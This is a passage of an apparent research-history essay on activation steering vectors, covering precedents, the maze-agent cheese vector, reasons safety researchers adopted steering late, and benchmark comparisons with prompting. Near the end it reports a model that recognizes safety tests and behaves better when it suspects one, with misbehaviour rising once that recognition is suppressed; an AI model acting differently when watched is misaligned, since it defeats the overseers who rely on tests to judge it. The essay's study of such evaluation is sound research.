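| Larsen and colleagues, White | Difference between averages | The input to an image decoder |
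| Upchurch and colleagues | Difference between averages | The activations that a new image had to match |
| Anthony Bau and colleagues | Difference between averages | Single neurons in a running translation model |
| Giulianelli and colleagues | Trained probe | Activations in a running language model |
| Subramani and colleagues | Optimization for a chosen sentence | Activations in a running language model |
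| Mini and colleagues | One contrast pair | Activations in a running game-playing agent |
| Turner and colleagues | One contrast pair | Activations in a running language model |

Turner and colleagues combined two existing techniques. They computed a vector by subtraction, without training, which Subramani and colleagues had not done but image researchers had been doing since 2015. They then used the vector to change the activations of a running language model, as others had done in 2018 and 2022. Even the combination had a partial precedent in the 2018 translation experiments, which edited only a few neurons. Turner and colleagues changed a whole layer at once and specified the change with a pair of ordinary phrases. One commenter also pointed to their own 2022 paper, which built a "type vector" from a language model's vocabulary to indicate what kind of answer the model should give, but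 did not explain how similar the two methods were.

The case for novelty is stronger for the maze experiments than for the language experiments, because the earlier researchers who worked on agents had not redirected one with a difference between its own activations. The conjecture was also new in its aim, which was to change the goals of a trained system. Researchers had previously deleted a direction from word vectors to try to make them less biased.

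Using a single contrast pair required little data or computation, but the older practice of combining many examples sometimes worked better. Turner and colleagues spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French and failed to find one. A reader of their post then took three sentences from Wikipedia with their French translations, and made mixed versions that began in English and switched to French at different points. The reader subtracted the activations for the English originals from those for the mixed versions and added up the differences. Adding this sum to the activations of a small GPT-2 model made it start to switch to French in the middle of an English text. The same sum worked on GPT-2-XL, although neither model's French made much sense. Larsen and colleagues had averaged over many examples in 2015, and White had explained in 2016 how to keep unwanted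 traits out of the average. Turner and colleagues cited both papers in their post but had not yet tried averaging.

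## Why safety researchers did not use it earlier

Mini and colleagues found the cheese vector by subtraction, a method image researchers had used since 2015. They also relied on an agent, a training method and a game that other people had built, and the dates of those parts show how early someone could have run the experiment.

### The earliest possible date

The agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 training method that limits how much each update can change a policy. Its network design comes from IMPALA, a 2018 system for training agents on many machines at once. The maze is one of the 16 games in Procgen, which *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen.

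*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea of giving a maze agent a misleading goal to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who proposed it in 2019. Hubinger wanted to train an agent on mazes with a green arrow at the end, then move the arrow and see whether the agent went to the arrow or to the end.

| Part of the experiment | Date |
|---|---|
| Vectors from subtracted averages, in image models | 2015 |
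| PPO | July 2017 |
| IMPALA network | 2018 |
| Hubinger's maze proposal | September 2019 |
| Procgen | December 2019 |
| First maze agents with a wrong goal | May 2021 |
| Agents trained with larger cheese regions | Between May 2021 and 2022 |
| Cheese vector | January 2023 |

The 5-by-5 agent that Mini and colleagues mainly studied did not yet exist in May 2021. According to Langosco and colleagues, David Krueger joined them after they had released the first version of their paper, and then proposed varying the size of the cheese region. That experiment produced the 5-by-5 agent.

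The compute needed for training was not a serious obstacle. According to Cobbe and colleagues, 200 million steps of PPO on one game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, plus 60 hours of ordinary processor time. At that rate, training all 15 maze agents would have taken about 15 days on one graphics processor. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a higher figure, four processors for about 24 hours per run, and its researchers left out some games to save money. But each run used 750 million frames, nearly four times as many, so the two estimates agree. Once an agent was trained, computing the cheese vector took only two forward passes and a subtraction.

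The experiment would have been harder to run before 2019. It needed an agent that could competently pursue a wrong goal in new levels, and many earlier agents could not handle new levels at all. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as in the older Atari games, the agents became good at those levels but learned almost nothing that helped with others. A small network that researchers often used for Atari games almost completely failed to learn Procgen.

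Someone could have done the maze experiment in early 2020, about three years before anyone did, by restricting the cheese to one corner during training. CoinRun might have allowed an even earlier start, since it came out before the rest of Procgen. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent that Hilton and colleagues edited in 2020 also learned on levels that ended at a coin, so it may have had the same fault. If so, they had a network with a wrong goal and a working way to edit its activations, but no one had yet tested for the fault by moving the coin.

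### Few researchers, working on other problems

The best records from the time are surveys and research plans. They show what safety researchers worked on but not why they left other things undone, so any explanation of why they did not use vector addition earlier is partly inference.

Rohin Shah published *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* in January 2020. He chose from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. They covered questions such as whether advanced AI would pursue goals of its own, how a machine could learn human values, and how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, for example by judging a debate between a system and a copy of itself. Shah wrote that he had "barely touched on" interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, because he had not been following it. His review shows that someone could keep up with hundreds of articles on alignment without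 following the field that steering came from, though it can't show how much interpretability research there was.

Research plans also prioritized training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning a reward function from people's judgements and then training agents to maximize it. It listed interpretability among five ways to increase trust in the trained agents.

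Hubinger came closer to steering in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (September 2019), which describes five experiments that researchers could already try. One was to train an agent in an environment where several simple goals would explain its reward equally well, then test which goal it had learned, as Langosco and colleagues later did. Another was to train a network to predict rewards, search for inputs on which its predictions were most wrong, and train it again on those. As an extension, Hubinger suggested searching for activations instead of inputs. This would mean changing a network's activations on purpose, but only to find errors to correct with more training. None of the five experiments changed activations to redirect an agent.

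Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought more about the inside of networks than almost anyone else in the field. Hubinger described his thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which he posted as evhub in November 2019. Olah saw four ways in which interpretability could make AI safer:

- Researchers could inspect a system before releasing it, and discard it and train another if it had learned something dangerous.
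- They could design systems deliberately instead of by trial and error.
- They could reward a system during training for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer.
- They could learn about the world by studying what a network had learned, without building an agent that acts.

Olah's list of ways interpretability could make AI safer did not include editing a finished network while it runs. Steering would seem most useful for the first item on the list, but the remedy there was to start again. Olah also thought that interpretability had plenty of easy results still to find because so few people worked on it. Most people built a career in machine learning by beating the best score on a benchmark, so he had helped to found *Distill*, a journal for research that explained networks instead. Hilton and colleagues, including Olah, published their CoinRun study there a year later.

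The maze research depended on programmes that brought new people into the field. Langosco and colleagues thank the AI Safety Camp for bringing them together, and the mentorship programme SERI MATS supported two of the four lead authors on Mini and colleagues' paper. Safety groups were also small. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* reports that the group working on shard theory, the hypothesis that had raised hopes for steering, had about four to six people and started only in spring 2022. Another group, which started in 2019, had about two full-time researchers.

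In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people in the field often complained that the safety movement had relied too much on theoretical arguments and had been too insular. They disagreed about which mistakes mattered most, and people may judge a period too harshly when they look back on it after the field's methods have changed.

Lack of attention is the explanation best supported by documents of the time. When a field has few people and many ideas to try, a simple experiment can go untried for years even if nobody has a reason to reject it. But this can't explain everything, because Hilton and colleagues were already studying and editing an agent's internals in 2020.

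### Separate literatures

Safety researchers may also have missed the idea because they did not read the research on word vectors and image generators. Consistent with this, Mini and colleagues' paper cites nothing on word analogies, image generators or removing bias from word vectors.

*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (beren, spring 2023) lists evidence that networks represent concepts as directions, starting with older work on faces, where moving along a direction added sunglasses or long hair. It adds that researchers had not yet applied such findings "at scale for alignment". This is one person's impression, but beren knew both the image research and the safety research.

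However, the maze researchers found their vector without the image literature, so not knowing those older papers can't be what stopped everyone else. The separation between the literatures better explains why safety researchers later had to relearn that averaging many examples helps. People also moved between the fields. Alec Radford co-wrote both the 2015 paper about smiling faces and the 2017 paper about the sentiment neuron, the second while at OpenAI, where Olah's team later worked.

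### The expectation that it would not work

Many researchers would have expected an added vector to disrupt the network. After multiplying and adding, each layer usually applies a rule such as replacing negative numbers with zero, so the same addition can have different effects. Suppose a vector lowers one activation by 1 just before this rule. An activation of 3 becomes 2, and the next layer receives the whole change. An activation of 0.4 becomes −0.6, which the rule turns into 0, so the next layer receives a change of only 0.4. Such distortions could build up over a network's many layers.

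Even after seeing the method work, Turner asked in March 2023 why it didn't "break all kinds of internal computations". He had also expected the agent's attraction to the corner to be mixed up with information about the walls, which would have made the vector work in only one maze. He already had the cheese vector when he first tried to compute the top-right vector, yet he gave the attempt a 30% chance of working. Mini and colleagues also wrote that the results surprised them, because the network had never been trained with such additions.

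Readers of beren's post suggested why networks tolerate added vectors. If a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions have to overlap slightly, and each active concept adds small errors to the others. A network that reacted sharply to such errors would perform badly, so training should favour networks that still work when a moderate vector is added to their activations. The rule for negative numbers also has no effect on activations that stay positive, so an added vector that pushes few activations past zero changes the next layer much as it would in a linear network.

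Other readers doubted the whole idea. One called the evidence "a big non sequitur", and another pointed to experiments in which some information about a concept remained after researchers removed its direction. A third argued that machine learning researchers know linear algebra well enough that they should already have found decisive evidence if networks were nearly linear, though this argument is weak if few people had looked.

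Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also recalls that for decades most people thought it was impossible to understand what happens inside a network. In 2019 Hubinger wrote in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah, unlike many safety researchers, believed very strong interpretability was possible. But steering requires much less understanding than Olah hoped for. Turner steered the maze agent while admitting that he didn't know why the method worked.

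The surprise and the pessimism are both documented, but we can only infer that they kept anyone from trying. There was also evidence against the pessimism by 2018, because researchers had changed the activations of translation and language models as they ran, and the models had still produced mostly sensible text.

### Discouragement from word vectors

There is little evidence that research on bias in word vectors discouraged safety researchers from trying steering. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that word vectors still contain stereotypes after researchers delete a gender direction. The timing would fit a loss of confidence in directions just before the maze experiment became possible. But the maze paper cites nothing from the debate over bias, so its researchers may not have known about the result. The result also concerned deleting a direction, while the simplest form of steering adds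 one. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) even took the original paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues as encouragement, citing it in *AXBENCH* among the work behind the hypothesis that networks represent concepts linearly. Without statements from people who gave up on steering because of the bias results, this explanation remains a guess.

### No agent with a known wrong goal

Mini and colleagues say they chose their network because it had learned a wrong goal. No one had demonstrated such an agent before Langosco and colleagues published in May 2021, although Hubinger had proposed one 20 months earlier. The lack of a suitable agent is a documented obstacle for this experiment.

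Even after 2021, it could be hard to tell what an agent's goal was. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, in levels with more chests than keys. In new levels with more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

Their CoinRun agent was even more confusing. Training produced both a policy, which chose the actions, and an estimate of future reward. The estimate was highest when the agent stood next to the wall at the end of a level, and a coin in the picture made no clear difference. To see whether the agent would stop at the wall, the researchers made it passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. Training had taught the policy to go right and had tied the reward estimate to the wall, but it had not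 tied either one to the coin. Hilton and colleagues had looked for important features in the reward estimate, but someone who looked there for the agent's goal could have edited the wrong thing.

But steering does not require a faulty agent. Researchers could have shown that a simple vector can redirect a policy by turning any competent maze agent away from cheese. The wait for an agent that had learned the wrong goal therefore explains when the maze experiment happened better than it explains why no one had steered a different agent earlier.

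### Models too small to have the right concepts

A vector for honesty can work only if the network represents something like honesty, and that might take a large model. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah thought in 2019 that weaker networks rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones, and that stronger networks have clearer concepts. His example was that Inception, an image classifier from 2014, was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet.

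Safety researchers also had little reason to worry about the goals of language models at the time. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger suggested testing whether GPT-2 could play chess or a new game from a description of the rules, which would suggest that it had learned to plan. He thought language models were probably not yet advanced enough to be truly goal-directed.

This explains why no one was subtracting deception from a model in 2019, but not why no one was steering at all, because much smaller networks had usable directions. The maze agent had 3.5 million weights and biases, and a single neuron in the 2017 review model tracked sentiment. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL to write about weddings in May 2023, but the model had been public since November 2019, so they could have done the same experiment three and a half years earlier.

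### Easier ways to change behaviour

Retraining can be a simple fix for a known fault. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the CoinRun agent went for the coin much more often in new levels, and more variety helped further. Anyone who could build such levels had little need for a steering vector, although variety worked less quickly in the maze.

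This solution requires knowing which feature the agent has confused with its goal. Researchers who have not noticed that the coin is always on the right have no reason to move it. Steering has a similar weakness, because someone has to choose the two inputs to subtract, but it does not require another training run.

By 2017 researchers were also training agents from people's preferences, and this approach became the usual way to make language models follow instructions. Mini and colleagues describe training on preferences or demonstrations as the most popular way of steering AI. Researchers who wanted to change a model's behavior therefore already had a method that worked and was improving quickly. This probably reduced interest in steering, and later comparisons suggest that choosing training was sensible. But the plans from 2018 and 2019 do not mention steering as an option, even to reject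 it in favor of training.

### Whether there was a delay at all

Fairness researchers could reasonably argue that safety work began using vector arithmetic seven years before the maze experiments, since their own work also aims to find or reduce unwanted behaviour. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a direction from word vectors to make software less biased. By 2020, two groups had used directions in image generators to audit face classifiers for bias.

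However, the 2016 method changed stored word vectors, and the audits changed the pictures that a classifier received. Neither changed the activations of a decision-making network to redirect it. For that use, the gap runs from about early 2020, when the parts of the maze experiment were ready, to January 2023. For language models, the gap is shorter and less clear, because Giulianelli and colleagues corrected verbs with a probe in 2018 and Subramani and colleagues added steering vectors in 2022. So researchers who call their work AI safety were about three years late with one kind of experiment, rather than ten years late with the whole idea.

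### What an earlier start would have gained

The cost of those three years depends on how useful steering is. Wu and colleagues compared it with prompting and fine-tuning on two open language models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make the models bring each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

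score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model can't score well by repeating the name of a bridge and ignoring the question.

For each concept, the researchers had 72 examples with it and 72 without it. They tried 14 coefficients on half of the test instructions, chose the best one and measured its score on the other half. They also tested how well each method detected the concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

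| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | – |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Direction from a sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to split activations into many separate directions. The vector in the third row comes from a method invented by Wu and colleagues that adjusts one vector both to recognize a concept and to make suitable answers more likely.

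Prompting beat the difference in means, and its lead grew with the size of the model. The average score for prompts rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for the difference in means stayed at about 0.24. With every steering method, larger coefficients also made the models worse at following instructions. Training the vector more than doubled its score but lost some of the simplicity that had made steering attractive.

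The probe detected concepts almost as well as the difference in means but steered less than half as well. The best direction for separating two groups is not always the best for steering. Two of the three simplest directions were much better for reading a network than for changing it, and the third, the autoencoder's, was not especially good at either.

The test favours prompting because a request to mention a bridge, for example, is easy to make and unlikely to be refused. Many of the concepts also came from automatic descriptions of an autoencoder's directions, which Wu and colleagues say tend to concern particular words instead of broader ideas. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how steering would perform on a model that hides something or ignores its instructions, where safety researchers most hoped to use it.

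An attempt at Google DeepMind ended similarly. *Steering Gemini with BiDPO* (2025), by Turner and several colleagues, describes vectors trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The vectors made early versions of Gemini 1.5 more truthful on a standard test. But prompting worked much better on the next version, the vectors no longer beat it, and the team stopped the project.

Steering has been more useful for testing models. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave well only because of the test, and a prompt telling it that the situation is real may just make it more suspicious. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, describes how researchers found directions linked to this recognition and suppressed them while the model ran. In some of the tests, the model then misbehaved more often. Researchers can't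 get this evidence simply by asking the model, because they need to see how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

If safety researchers had started steering models with vectors in 2020, they would probably not have gained a much better way to control them, since training and prompting were already improving faster. They could have learned sooner which vectors transfer between situations and how often steering has side effects. Tests like Anthropic's would still have been impossible until models could tell when someone was testing them.
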